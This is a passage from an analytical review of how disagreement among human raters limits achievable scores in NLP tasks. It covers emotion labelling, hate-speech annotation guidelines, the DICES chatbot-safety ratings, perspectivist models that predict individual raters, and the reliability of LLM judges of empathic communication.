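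Three of the four trained classifiers have nearly the same error, even though one is considerably larger than the others. Inoshita takes this as a sign that they have reached the ceiling. But a shared limitation could also explain it, because all of them are small by current standards and learned from the same labels. The only large language model in the test, GPT-4o-mini from 2024, has a larger error, so even the minimum of 33% doesn't apply to it.

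Newer models have not done better on these comments when used without fine-tuning. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared models' label distributions with those of human raters on 2,000 GoEmotions texts, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The same RoBERTa classifier averaged 0.299, against 0.558 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.587 for Claude Haiku 4.5. On texts where all the raters had chosen the same emotion, RoBERTa's distance was 0.10, while the models without fine-tuning ranged from 0.31 to 0.56.

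Disagreement among raters can't explain much of a gap on unanimous texts, though three raters will have happened to agree on some contested texts. The instructions also differed. Inoshita and colleagues told the models to select every emotion that applied, while the human raters were told to choose only those they were reasonably confident about. Both commercial models overused "disapproval" and underused "neutral", as one would expect from a lower threshold for choosing an emotion. RoBERTa had learned the raters' threshold from thousands of examples. The study did not estimate a ceiling, but even a perfect forecast would differ somewhat from a distribution based on three votes, so part of RoBERTa's 0.299 can't be eliminated either.

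Clearer test items leave less doubt about a strong model's errors. For *Chiaroscuro for Emotions*, Bommana, Saim and Jiang (2026) used GPT-5.2 to write 1,000 short scenes in which one event pleases one person and upsets another, without naming either emotion. Two raters chose from five positive and five negative emotions, then discussed their disagreements to settle on a final label. The best of seven models, GPT-5.5, had a macro F1 of 0.673. Calculated from the published results for each emotion, its agreement with the final label was about 60% for the pleased characters and 77% for the upset ones. Before their discussion, the two raters had agreed with each other on 84% and 88%, respectively.

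Under random-rater scoring, the ceiling is at least as high as the agreement between two raters. If a single rater had supplied the answer key, disagreement could therefore account for at most 16 of GPT-5.5's 40 points of error on the positive emotions. The raters instead settled the labels by discussion, which should make them easier to match. Much of the error comes from overuse of "relief", which GPT-5.5 answered for about 500 of the 1,000 pleased characters and the raters chose for 221. The model answered "joy" for only a fifth of the characters the raters had given that label. Bommana and colleagues had defined relief narrowly, as requiring a threat that then passes, so a model that applied the word more loosely would make this mistake.

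## Offensive and unsafe text: do instructions or raters explain the disagreement?

Bommana and colleagues gave "relief" a narrow definition, and Demszky and colleagues told raters to fall back on "neutral" when unsure. Choices like these affect how often raters agree, but a dataset with only one set of instructions can't show by how much. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect for hate speech by giving different people different instructions for the same texts.

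Sixty crowdworkers in the UK were randomly assigned to three groups of 20, and each group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group was asked to give personal opinions and ignore what other people might think. The other two were asked to set their own feelings aside and judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. One of these two groups had detailed guidelines, while the other had only a one-sentence definition, which counted a post as hate speech if it was abusive and targeted a protected group or its members.

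| Instructions | Two raters agree | Fleiss' kappa | Lowest reachable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 | 15–26% |
| Criteria, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | 16–28% |
| Criteria, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 3–6% |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. The last column is calculated from the agreement figures, using the range given earlier for yes/no items under random-rater scoring. Even at the ends of those ranges that give the smallest reduction, the detailed guidelines cut the lowest reachable error from 15.4% to 6.3%, or by 59%. If a model's error were 25%, the irreducible share would be at least 62% against the personal opinions and at most 25% against the labels made with detailed guidelines.

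Asking people to be objective had no visible effect by itself. Raters given the short definition agreed with each other no more often than raters giving personal opinions, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little guidance tend to apply their own views however the question is worded. Raters for many datasets get about as much guidance as the group with the short definition.

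Röttger and colleagues chose only unusually contested posts, on which three earlier raters had split 2–1, half with a hateful majority and half without. Guidelines have less disagreement to remove on ordinary posts, where most answers are obvious. A 2–1 vote can also be a poor guide to how new raters will label a post. The kappas imply that a single answer made up about 80% of the labels in each new group. Since the earlier majorities were evenly divided, at least 29% of the new answers contradicted the earlier majority label for the same post.

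### One rule or many opinions

The detailed guidelines may have changed what people reported without changing what they thought. Raters can find a post hateful even when they follow a rule that excludes it. If the first group is typical of a platform's users, the labels of a model that matched the guidelines perfectly would still differ from individual users' judgments of posts like these at least 15% of the time. Whether those differences count as errors depends on what the labels are for.

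Röttger and colleagues distinguish prescriptive from descriptive labelling. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply one belief, which the guidelines spell out. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own beliefs, as in a survey.

A social media company needs a prescriptive dataset because it moderates posts under a written policy, and a classifier trained on a mixture of personal opinions will not apply that policy consistently. Disagreement between raters also helps with quality control, since it shows that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. People can also inspect and challenge a written rule, which they can't do with the unstated standards behind a majority vote. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) similarly argues that most hate-speech datasets exist to train classifiers and should therefore ideally be prescriptive.

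The rule is hard to write. Guidelines that covered every possible post would be endless (a set leaked from Facebook in 2021 ran to 300 pages), and raters need training and time to apply them. Even legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Whoever writes the guidelines also decides which belief raters must apply, and may never have consulted the people hate speech targets.

High agreement among raters doesn't guarantee that the rule is good. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe a project that sorted American television programmes by type of violence. The researchers concentrated on getting raters to agree, and ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

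Descriptive labels suit anyone who wants to know how people will react to a text, and they can show where people agree or disagree. Röttger and colleagues cite a survey across eight countries in which views on the harm of sexually explicit language varied widely, while people everywhere considered support for mass murder very harmful. But a descriptive dataset needs dozens or hundreds of raters per text, drawn from a defined population. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts. Researchers also can't treat low agreement as a sign of poor quality, so they need other ways to spot careless work.

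Many datasets don't clearly belong to either type. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 collections of hateful or abusive text and judged only five strongly aligned with one approach. The collection that supplied their 200 posts was one of the unclear ones. It gave raters a short definition that included the author's perceived intent, which each rater had to guess. A ceiling calculated from such labels mixes differences of opinion with different readings of the instructions, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

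The wording of the question can also change the answer even when nobody disputes the facts. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people judged clothing against a dress code. They were less likely to say that an outfit broke the code than that it had the features the code prohibited, perhaps because they were thinking about the penalty. Raters whose guidelines ask them to tick off features may therefore flag more texts than they would want to punish.

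### A hundred raters for every conversation

The other way to study disagreement is to keep the instructions fixed and recruit many more people. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to study chatbot safety. In conversations of up to five turns, people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something undesirable. Raters then judged whether its last reply was safe.

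In the larger of DICES's two parts, 173 raters from the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. In the smaller part, 123 American raters each judged all 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and white raters in each of three age groups. They then removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 57 women and 47 men, of whom 25 were white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Nearly half were in the youngest age group.

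With 104 ratings per conversation, the main statistical problem in GoEmotions almost disappears. The observed share of raters giving each answer is close to the true share for this population, and researchers can draw samples of three or five ratings to see how misleading so few raters would have been.

Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". These labels summarise answers to 16 narrower questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A rating counted as unsafe if the rater answered yes to any of them. This rule amplifies small error rates. A rater who considers a reply harmless but has a 1% chance of wrongly answering yes to each question would label it unsafe 15% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁶). The rule can also conceal disagreement, because two raters who object to different things both give an "unsafe" rating.

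In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on DICES and two collections of texts rated for offensiveness, D3CODE and POPQUORN. Two raters of the same text gave the same yes/no answer between 63% and 71% of the time, depending on the dataset. At 63% agreement, the ceiling under random-rater scoring lies between 63% and 76%, and at 71% it lies between 71% and 82%. Recruiting more raters made these estimates more precise but didn't increase agreement. Aroyo and colleagues say that a diverse pool of raters disagrees much more often.

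*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) proposes an index for testing whether that disagreement follows demographic lines, and applies it to the smaller DICES set. The index is the level of agreement among a group's members divided by their level of agreement with everyone else. If a group's members had an alpha of 0.24 among themselves and 0.20 with outsiders, the index would be 1.2. A value near 1 means that the group has no distinctive outlook on the task, however much or little people agree overall.

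To test whether a value could be due to chance, they shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters many times and recalculate. This keeps each person's answers together, because 350 answers from one person are not independent. Some groups differed significantly from the rest.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analysed the DICES ratings using statistical models that allow race and gender to interact. According to Prabhakaran and colleagues' summary, safety ratings did not differ substantially by race alone or by gender alone, but they did differ between combinations of the two. This can happen if, for example, women are stricter than men in one racial group and more lenient in another, because the differences may cancel out in the overall averages for women and men.

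The evidence for any particular combination of race and gender is weak, though. Five racial groups and two genders make ten combinations with about ten raters in each, so one or two unusually strict raters can shift a group's average. Results also depend on the measure. Latino raters agreed with one another most when agreement was measured by alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least when the measure was the share of raters who gave the most popular answer, without that correction.

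### How much a group can explain

Wang and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in raters' answers to the same text is due to differences between demographic groups. No single characteristic, such as age or gender, explained more than 1.7% of that variation in DICES, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 6.2% in D3CODE, which draws raters from several world regions. Pairs of raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from different groups.

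Percentages this small raise the ceiling only slightly, if at all. In the earlier example of a comment that 60% of raters call offensive, knowing which of two equal groups a rater belonged to raised the best possible score from 60% to 90%, because group membership explained two-thirds of the variation. If it explained only 1.7%, about 66% of one group and 54% of the other would call the comment offensive. The best prediction for both groups would still be "offensive", so the ceiling would stay at 60%. At 6.2%, the shares would be about 72% and 48%, and the ceiling would rise to 62%.

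Those are averages over many texts, and groups can differ far more on texts that concern them. Wang and colleagues also considered one characteristic at a time. Still, demographic labels leave most of the disagreement on these datasets unexplained.

### A separate prediction for each rater

Perspectivism doesn't depend on demographics. In its simplest form, it means that dataset creators should release every rater's labels as well as the majority label. DICES does this, so others can reuse it for purposes its creators didn't plan. *SimBench* (2025), for instance, uses the larger DICES set to test how well language models simulate human answers.

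A further step is to train a model on the individual labels. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, tested a design that predicts every rater's label separately. Their main dataset has 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, labelled for hate speech by 18 people, about three per post. The method works as follows:

1. A language model, BERT, turns the post into a list of 768 numbers that represent its content. All raters share this part.
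2. Each of the 18 raters has a small extra layer, called a head, that turns those numbers into a prediction of that rater's label.
3. During training, the method compares predictions with real labels only for the raters who judged the post, and ignores the other heads. Each rater's labels adjust that rater's head, while everyone's labels adjust the shared part.
4. For a new post, all 18 heads make a prediction. The majority of their answers becomes the model's label, and the split between them is an estimate of how much people would disagree.

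One post asked whether the Democrats were guilty of treason. Only seven of the model's 18 heads predicted "hate", so the model classified the post as "not hate" but predicted that raters would disagree. A quarter of the post's actual raters had called it hateful. An ordinary model trained on majority labels classified it as "hate".

Scored against the majority labels, the model with 18 heads had an F1 of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for the ordinary model. Davani and colleagues suggest that majority labels are inconsistent, since two posts with the same phrase can get opposite labels because different people judged them. The ordinary model found more of the hateful posts (69% against 60%), but only half of the posts it flagged were hateful by majority vote, compared with 59% for the 18-head model. A moderator who worries most about missing hate speech might prefer the ordinary model.

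Training 18 separate models took about seven times as long and gave a worse F1, 53.5, because some raters had labelled too few posts. The same shortage affected GoEmotions. With all 82 raters, the multi-head model scored higher than the ordinary one on two of six emotions. When Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels each, it scored higher on four, though the two models' ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

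The split between the heads was more useful. On the Gab posts, it tracked real disagreement better than the usual measures of a model's confidence did. It was also wider when the model missed the majority label, averaging 0.170 compared with 0.049 when the model matched it, on a scale where an even split scores 0.25. A platform could send posts with a high score to a human moderator.

Part of the remaining error is hard to attribute to the model, because the answer key is the majority vote of only about three raters. But that doesn't explain every mistake. For example, all the real raters marked "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" as hateful, but only eight of the 18 heads did.

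Later comparisons have given mixed results. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) grouped raters who tend to agree and modelled each group instead of each person. This outperformed both majority labels and individual models, and required fewer resources than training a model for each rater. The method doesn't need raters' ages or races, because it builds the groups from their labels.

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, were less successful in finding contested texts. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labelled that dialect's comments for sexism. They then trained models on majority labels, label distributions or individual raters' labels. The models made more errors on comments the raters disagreed on. Training on distributions brought predictions closer to the raters' labels on those comments,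 but further from them on unanimous ones. Models trained on distributions or individual labels did not reliably identify which comments were contested.

That may be partly a limit of the data, since three raters often agree by chance on a contested comment. But disagreement doesn't explain everything. GPT-5.6 Terra tended to flag religious advice about modest dress, while the smaller trained models missed sexism that was only implied. The two kinds of model had fairly similar overall scores against the majority labels, so the scores alone would not have shown that they made opposite mistakes.

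### Choosing whose labels count

Predictions of individual raters' judgments still have to be combined. Davani and colleagues gave every rater one vote. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) instead lets the system's user decide how to combine them. Gordon was also lead author of the disagreement deconvolution, which estimated how many people a classifier's verdicts would leave dissatisfied, while *Jury Learning* addresses who those people should be.

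A user specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six men and six women divided evenly between four racial groups. The system draws matching raters from the training data, predicts how each would rate the comment, and combines the predictions into a verdict. It repeats the draw many times so that the verdict doesn't depend on a single selection. The user can see each juror's predicted vote and the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. Juries can also vary with the subject, for example by including more religious people when a comment is about religion.

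Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose the makeup of juries for judging toxicity. Compared with the pool of raters behind a large toxicity dataset, these juries gave 2.9 times as much representation to people who weren't white and 31.5 times as much to non-binary people. Using these juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments.

This is consistent with the finding that demographics explain only a few percent of the variation, because a small shift in opinion is enough to reverse a close vote. If 52% of one jury would call a comment toxic and 48% of another would, the juries reach opposite verdicts although they hardly differ. The 14% therefore measures how many decisions depend on the choice of jury, and doesn't imply that the groups hold very different views.

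The predictions for individuals were much better than those of a standard model, which predicts the same rating for everyone. On five-point toxicity ratings, the average error was 0.62 for the chosen jurors, against 1.05 for the standard model. The error was thus about 41% lower when the system knew whom it was predicting. A better text-only model might also have improved on 1.05, so this doesn't show that the text-only ceiling was 41% too low. Much of the gain may come simply from accounting for some raters being stricter than others. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a fixed correction for each rater, up or down, made predictions for individuals far more accurate.

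Jury learning also improved predictions of the average rating, reducing the error from 0.41 to 0.27. Modelling individual raters can therefore help even a developer who only wants the consensus.

### Can demographics stand in for the person?

A model that has seen a rater's earlier labels can learn how strict that person is. A chatbot company usually has no such labels for its users, but it might know their age or country. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether such information improves predictions. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's behavior from a group average. For example, women may rate a type of comment as more toxic on average, but a particular woman may not.

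One study used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans to test whether demographics help predict raters' labels. It added a layer for each demographic group to Davani and colleagues' multi-head model, so that everyone aged 25 to 34, for example, shared one. A control version assigned raters to groups at random. If demographics mattered, the model with real groups would beat both the original and the control. For male raters, the F1 score was 68.0 without groups, 67.7 with real groups and 67.6 with random ones. For female raters, the scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4, respectively. None of the tested differences for gender, age, education or sexual orientation was statistically significant.

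The baseline in this experiment already had information about each rater, so the groups may have been redundant. A fairer test would measure what demographics add when the model has no other information about a person. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Beyond Demographics*, using five datasets that included the smaller DICES set and collections rated for offensiveness, politeness, intimacy and sentiment. They trained an open model, Llama 3 8B, in four ways: on the text alone; on the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education; on the text with an arbitrary identification number for the rater; and on the text with both.

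When the test used new texts but raters from the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little and the rater's identification number improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the number alone. When the test used raters who were not in the training data, adding information about the rater improved predictions at most negligibly over using the text alone.

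The small gain for familiar raters was largest for those whose combination of characteristics was unique in the test, so the description identified them individually. There was no consistent gain for raters with common profiles. The model had mostly learned the rating habits of individuals, for example the one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, and very little about how Hispanic women rate as a group.

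The identification numbers also helped the model reproduce the full range of answers on texts that divided people. So a good part of the disagreement that seems unpredictable from the text alone can be predicted when the panel of raters is fixed. The ceiling for text-only models is still a reasonable guide for people whose opinions the system has never seen.

Some studies do link disagreement to raters' backgrounds. Fleisig and colleagues report earlier work on hate speech in which race was an important predictor of disagreement, although gender and education weren't. Raters' social media use and whether they thought toxic content was a problem were also strong predictors. Other researchers found that LGBTQ raters tend to judge homophobic comments as more toxic than other people do. Broad collections like those Orlikowski and colleagues used contain few texts aimed at any one group, so such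 effects would be weaker in them.

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues offered another reason for the mixed findings. They used DICES, D3CODE and POPQUORN to test four models they had trained and nine they only prompted, and scored the same predictions at three levels. The table compares versions given no demographic profile to versions that had to reason about how the profile might affect the rater's reaction. Balanced accuracy gives the offensive and inoffensive answers equal weight, and squared error compares predicted shares with actual ones.

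| What the model predicts | Measure | Prompted: no profile | Prompted: with profile | Trained: no profile | Trained: with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater's answer | Balanced accuracy | 0.587 | 0.588 | 0.583 | 0.565 |
| A group's share | Squared error | 0.263 | 0.235 | 0.198 | 0.181 |
| All raters' share | Squared error | 0.191 | 0.128 | 0.120 | 0.075 |

Profiles did not help predict individual raters' answers, but they reduced the error in predicting the average of all raters by a third or more. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to the noise in individual answers. On a text that splits raters 60–40, even a perfect forecast has an expected squared error of 0.24 when compared with one rater's yes or no. When it is compared with the average of 81 raters, the mean number per DICES conversation in their data, the unavoidable error falls to about 0.003. If the same profile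 information reduced the error by 0.01 in both cases, the improvement would be almost invisible against 0.24 but obvious against 0.003.

Part of the benefit may have little to do with what a particular profile contains, because mentioning a specific person seems to make models predict more disagreement. Without profiles, models predicted too much consensus. For 37% of texts, they predicted that fewer than one rater in ten would object, but this was true of only 17% of texts. With profiles and reasoning, the figure fell to 26%. The models also picked up some real group tendencies, but when Wang and colleagues looked for reactions of a particular group to a particular text, the best version beat chance by less than four percentage points.

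Most of the models in the study are small, and the two commercial ones, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are well behind the best current models. A stronger model might know more about how groups react, but it could not use a demographic profile to predict how people who share that profile differ.

### Objections to keeping every view

Some raters will always be tired, confused or careless, and some of their labels express no view. Kraus and Kroll therefore criticise treating every answer to a subjective question as equally valid. Keeping these raters' answers in a dataset makes noise look like diversity of opinion and makes the ceiling on scores look too low. The traditional remedy is to drop raters who often disagree with the rest, but this also removes people who sincerely hold minority views.

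Fleisig and colleagues reply that researchers can check quality without using agreement between raters. They can insert control items on which no reasonable person would disagree, train raters beforehand, or test whether raters give the same answer when asked again, as Abercrombie and colleagues did. The DICES team looked at how fast raters worked and whether they ever varied their answers. These checks catch the worst cases, but Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere beliefs from error, poor task design and poor items needs more work.

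A more political worry is that perspectivism gives weight to views that deserve none. People who despise a group will find abuse of that group inoffensive, and a system that adapts to each user could show them more of it. Fleisig and colleagues similarly note that a personalised model might support misinformation its user already believes. They add that perspectivist researchers seldom state which disagreements they consider acceptable. Annotators can reasonably label a picture of a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". For hate speech, researchers usually don't define which labels would be as clearly wrong as "cat".

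Their answer is to set such limits openly before labelling starts. A project could rule that calls for violence are always hateful and ask for opinions only about the rest. A platform can also ban a slur even if descriptive labels show that a third of its users see nothing wrong with it. Majority voting doesn't keep harmful views out either, since a majority can be prejudiced. Raters who aren't Black are more likely to label African American English as toxic, and if they dominate the vote, the answer key will reflect that tendency.

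The hardest objection to jury learning is that somebody must still choose the jury. Whoever runs the classifier makes that choice, and Gordon and colleagues say the method's benefits depend on a well-intentioned user. A less scrupulous user could choose jurors who tolerate harassment and present their verdicts as the community's view. Choosing jurors by race or gender is also a crude way to obtain a range of opinions, because those characteristics reveal little about how an individual will rate a comment. *Jury Learning* reduces this problem by predicting the ratings of real individuals instead of an imagined typical member of each group, but the user still chooses jurors by category.

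Defenders of specified juries respond that every dataset has a panel, usually whoever signed up for the work. American workers on Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site that many researchers use, are younger and more often white than the US population. A specified jury at least lets outsiders see who was chosen and object. Fleisig and colleagues suggest deciding for each task how much to rely on experts and how much on everyone affected. For example, doctors should judge medical questions, and members of a community should judge questions about its rules. They also count lived experience as expertise, so people who are often the targets of a slur might have more say about it.

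There is a case for having either specialists or a crowd judge chatbot safety, and in DICES the choice changes many of the labels. Specialists in the company's safety team also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the majority of the crowd on 34% of them. On 30% the specialists saw a danger and most of the crowd didn't, while the reverse happened on only 4%.

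## Empathy ratings by experts, crowdworkers and recipients

Empathy ratings can come from specialists or a crowd, as in DICES, or from the person who received the reply. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings by experts, crowdworkers and language models on 200 text conversations in which one party describes a personal problem and another responds. Some conversations also had ratings from the person with the problem. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026.

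The study covers empathic communication, meaning wording that is likely to make someone feel understood. It leaves aside whether the writer feels anything.

### Four sets of questions

Researchers have not settled on one way to rate empathic communication, so Kumar and colleagues used four frameworks, each with its own questions and dataset, and took 50 conversations from each dataset.

*Empathetic Dialogues* (2018) consists of short chats between crowdworkers, one of whom describes a situation that fits a given emotion, such as guilt or fear. Raters give the listener's replies separate scores from 1 to 5 for empathy (whether they showed an understanding of the speaker's feelings), relevance, and how easy they were to follow.

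*EPITOME* (2020) measures empathy in replies to posts on mental health forums. Raters mark each of three features as absent, weak or strong. "Emotional reactions" express warmth, compassion or concern, "interpretations" communicate an understanding of the person's feelings and experiences, and "explorations" are attempts to learn more about them.

For *Perceived Empathy* (2024), people recorded accounts of complicated personal situations and strangers wrote replies. The paper's nine questions about the replies use a scale from 1 to 7. Six ask how much the reply would make the person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. The other three are about emotional support, practical advice and how much effort the writer made.

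Kumar and colleagues created the fourth framework, *Lend an Ear*. Participants spent four minutes at a time supporting a simulated partner who had a problem at work. Raters score the supporter from 1 to 5 on three recommended habits (validating emotions, encouraging the partner to say more, and paraphrasing to show understanding) and three discouraged ones (giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself, and dismissing emotions).

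That makes 21 questions. Three experts answered all of them, giving 1,050 ratings each. All three co-wrote the study. Two are senior communication professors, and the third is a junior scholar who trained with one of them. They received a brief overview and the same questions as the crowdworkers. Each conversation was rated by anywhere from one crowdworker in EPITOME to as many as 11 in Lend an Ear, and the researchers averaged the crowdworkers' ratings. The main language model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for comparison. All three models are well behind the best current ones.

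### How far the experts agreed

Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa that squares the distance between two ratings, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. Three pairs of experts and 21 questions give 63 expert kappas, which range from 0.11 to 0.84 with a median of 0.58. The table shows a selection. Its LLM and crowd columns compare LLM and crowdworker ratings with the median of the three experts' ratings.

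| Question | Pairs of experts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.74 to 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.62 to 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Emotional reactions (EPITOME) | 0.35 to 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.26 to 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
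| Demonstrating understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.37 to 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.35 to 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Experts agreed most on behavior they could point to in the text. To score explorations, a rater can look for a question about the person's experience, and the median kappa for the three pairs of experts was 0.76. To score interpretations, a rater has to decide whether the reply communicates understanding, and the median was 0.29. In one reply, the experts took "Being alone is difficult" as a weak sign of understanding because it paraphrased the other person's situation. A crowdworker rated the same reply as strong because of a different sentence, in which the writer mentioned getting back in touch with an old friend.

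The contrast between visible behavior and inferred understanding is less clear than those two medians suggest. On interpretations, two experts agreed with each other at 0.62, but their agreement with the third was only 0.26 and 0.29. The third seems to have read the question differently, which a discussion or an extra line of guidance might have resolved. The Lend an Ear question on demonstrating understanding names a visible behavior, paraphrasing, yet no pair of experts agreed above 0.47 on it.

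Comparisons between whole frameworks also need care. The preprint gives mean expert kappas of 0.41 for Empathetic Dialogues, 0.46 for EPITOME, 0.60 for Perceived Empathy and 0.55 for Lend an Ear, and criticises EPITOME for low reliability on two of its three questions. But those means match the kappas for one pair of experts. Averaged over all three pairs, the kappas are 0.44, 0.55, 0.61 and 0.55, so EPITOME is level with Lend an Ear, the researchers' own framework.

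Perceived Empathy has the highest agreement, but many of its nine questions measure nearly the same thing. Eight had a variance inflation factor above 10, so an expert's other answers predicted more than 90% of the variation in each of those answers. An expert who thinks a reply would make someone feel validated almost always thinks it would also make them feel affirmed and accepted. The nine kappas of around 0.6 are therefore much weaker evidence than nine independent results would be, and these questions make up almost half of the 21 behind the overall medians.

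### Why F1 gave a misleading picture

Many studies of LLM judges treat the experts' median rating as the correct answer and calculate an F1 score against it. Kumar and colleagues did the same to show the problems with this method.

F1 gives no credit for a near miss. If the experts' median on a seven-point scale is 6, a rating of 5 is as wrong as a rating of 1. Scales with more points produce more near misses. Experts averaged an F1 of 63.9 on EPITOME, which has three possible ratings, and 32.0 on Perceived Empathy, which has seven, even though their kappa was slightly higher on Perceived Empathy. Random guessing would score about 33 with three equally common ratings and 14 with seven.

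Researchers can avoid this problem by converting the scale to yes or no, but then the score depends on where they put the cut-off. When one expert and the crowd rated whether a reply would make the person feel accepted, the F1 between their ratings was 16.4 with each of the seven points on the scale as its own category. With only two categories, it ranged from 45 to 94.7, depending on the cut-off.

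A high binary F1 may show little. Suppose the cut-off is so low that 45 of 50 replies count as "accepting". A rater who says yes to every reply finds all 45 and is right 90% of the time, so the F1 is 94.7, but kappa is zero because the rater has not distinguished one reply from another. With a suitable cut-off, every question in Perceived Empathy had a binary F1 of 100, even though most of the kappas were between 0.4 and 0.6.

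### Is the LLM close to an expert?

Gemini's median kappa with the experts was 0.60, slightly higher than the experts' 0.58 with one another. Gemini's kappa was above the experts' median on ten questions, below it on ten and equal to it on one. Northwestern University's press release *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* reported that AI models judge empathy "almost as well as human experts".

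These two numbers come from different comparisons. The researchers compared the experts one to one, but compared the LLM with the median of all three, which is easier to match because it cancels some of each person's noise. The formulas for rating scales give a rough idea of how much this helps. Suppose the experts are interchangeable and any two of them agree at 0.58, and treat kappa as a correlation. A fourth expert would then agree with the average of the three at

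0.58 × √(3 / (1 + 2 × 0.58)) = 0.68

A median of three is a little noisier than an average, which lowers this figure to about 0.66. Either value is the fairer benchmark for the LLM's 0.60. An LLM that agrees with the median at 0.60 would agree with a single expert at a little over 0.50, whereas two experts agree with each other at 0.58. On these assumptions, the LLM was somewhat worse than a typical member of the panel.

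Under the same assumptions, a judge that always gave the average score of a very large panel of such experts would agree with the median of three at about 0.87 to 0.90, which is an estimate of the ceiling. Disagreement among the experts therefore accounts for 0.10 to 0.13 of the LLM's 0.40 shortfall from full agreement, or roughly a quarter to a third. A better model could in principle remove the rest.

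A table in the preprint's supplement has lower figures for the LLMs. Their median kappas with the experts range from 0.40 to 0.57 across three models and two styles of prompt. Gemini, with the style of prompt used for the main results, has a median of 0.53 there instead of 0.60. Comparing the model with each expert separately would produce a drop of about that size, but a different run could too. With 50 conversations per question, chance alone can move a kappa of 0.6 by almost 0.2 in either direction, so small differences on individual questions mean little.

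The LLM also had more help than the human raters. Its prompt contained several pages of advice on empathic communication, which the researchers based on their reading of the literature, with examples of poor replies and better alternatives. Its instructions were to look for validation before problem-solving and to treat unrequested advice as a fault. The prompt also included three conversations from the relevant dataset with the experts' scores. Part of the LLM's agreement with these three experts may therefore come from having learned their standards. This is a reasonable way to build a judge, but the result is specific to this panel, and another group of experts might score the same replies differently.

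Medians also hide the LLM's worst result, which was on whether the supporter dismissed the partner's emotions. Pairs of experts agreed at 0.35 to 0.51 on this question, while Gemini agreed with their median at 0.17. In the supplement, none of the three models exceeded 0.14 with either prompt. By the same formulas, a fourth expert would reach about 0.55 and a perfect judge at least 0.80, so disagreement among the experts explains at most about a quarter of Gemini's shortfall from perfect agreement. Clear dismissals may have been rare in the 50 conversations, which makes kappa unstable, but the experts agreed better with one another on the same conversations. This question probably matters more than most of the others for screening a support service for harmful replies.

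The experts might agree more if they were trained. Communication researchers normally write a detailed coding guide and train raters together until they reach a minimum level of agreement. These experts had no such training because the study gave everyone the same simple questions. Kumar and colleagues therefore call their expert figures a conservative lower bound, and cite earlier work in which trained raters reached an alpha of 0.73 on a different measure of supportive communication. More consistent experts would raise the ceiling. The LLM's score would also rise if its mismatches came from noise in the experts' ratings, but it could fall if the experts converged on a rule that the LLM doesn't follow.

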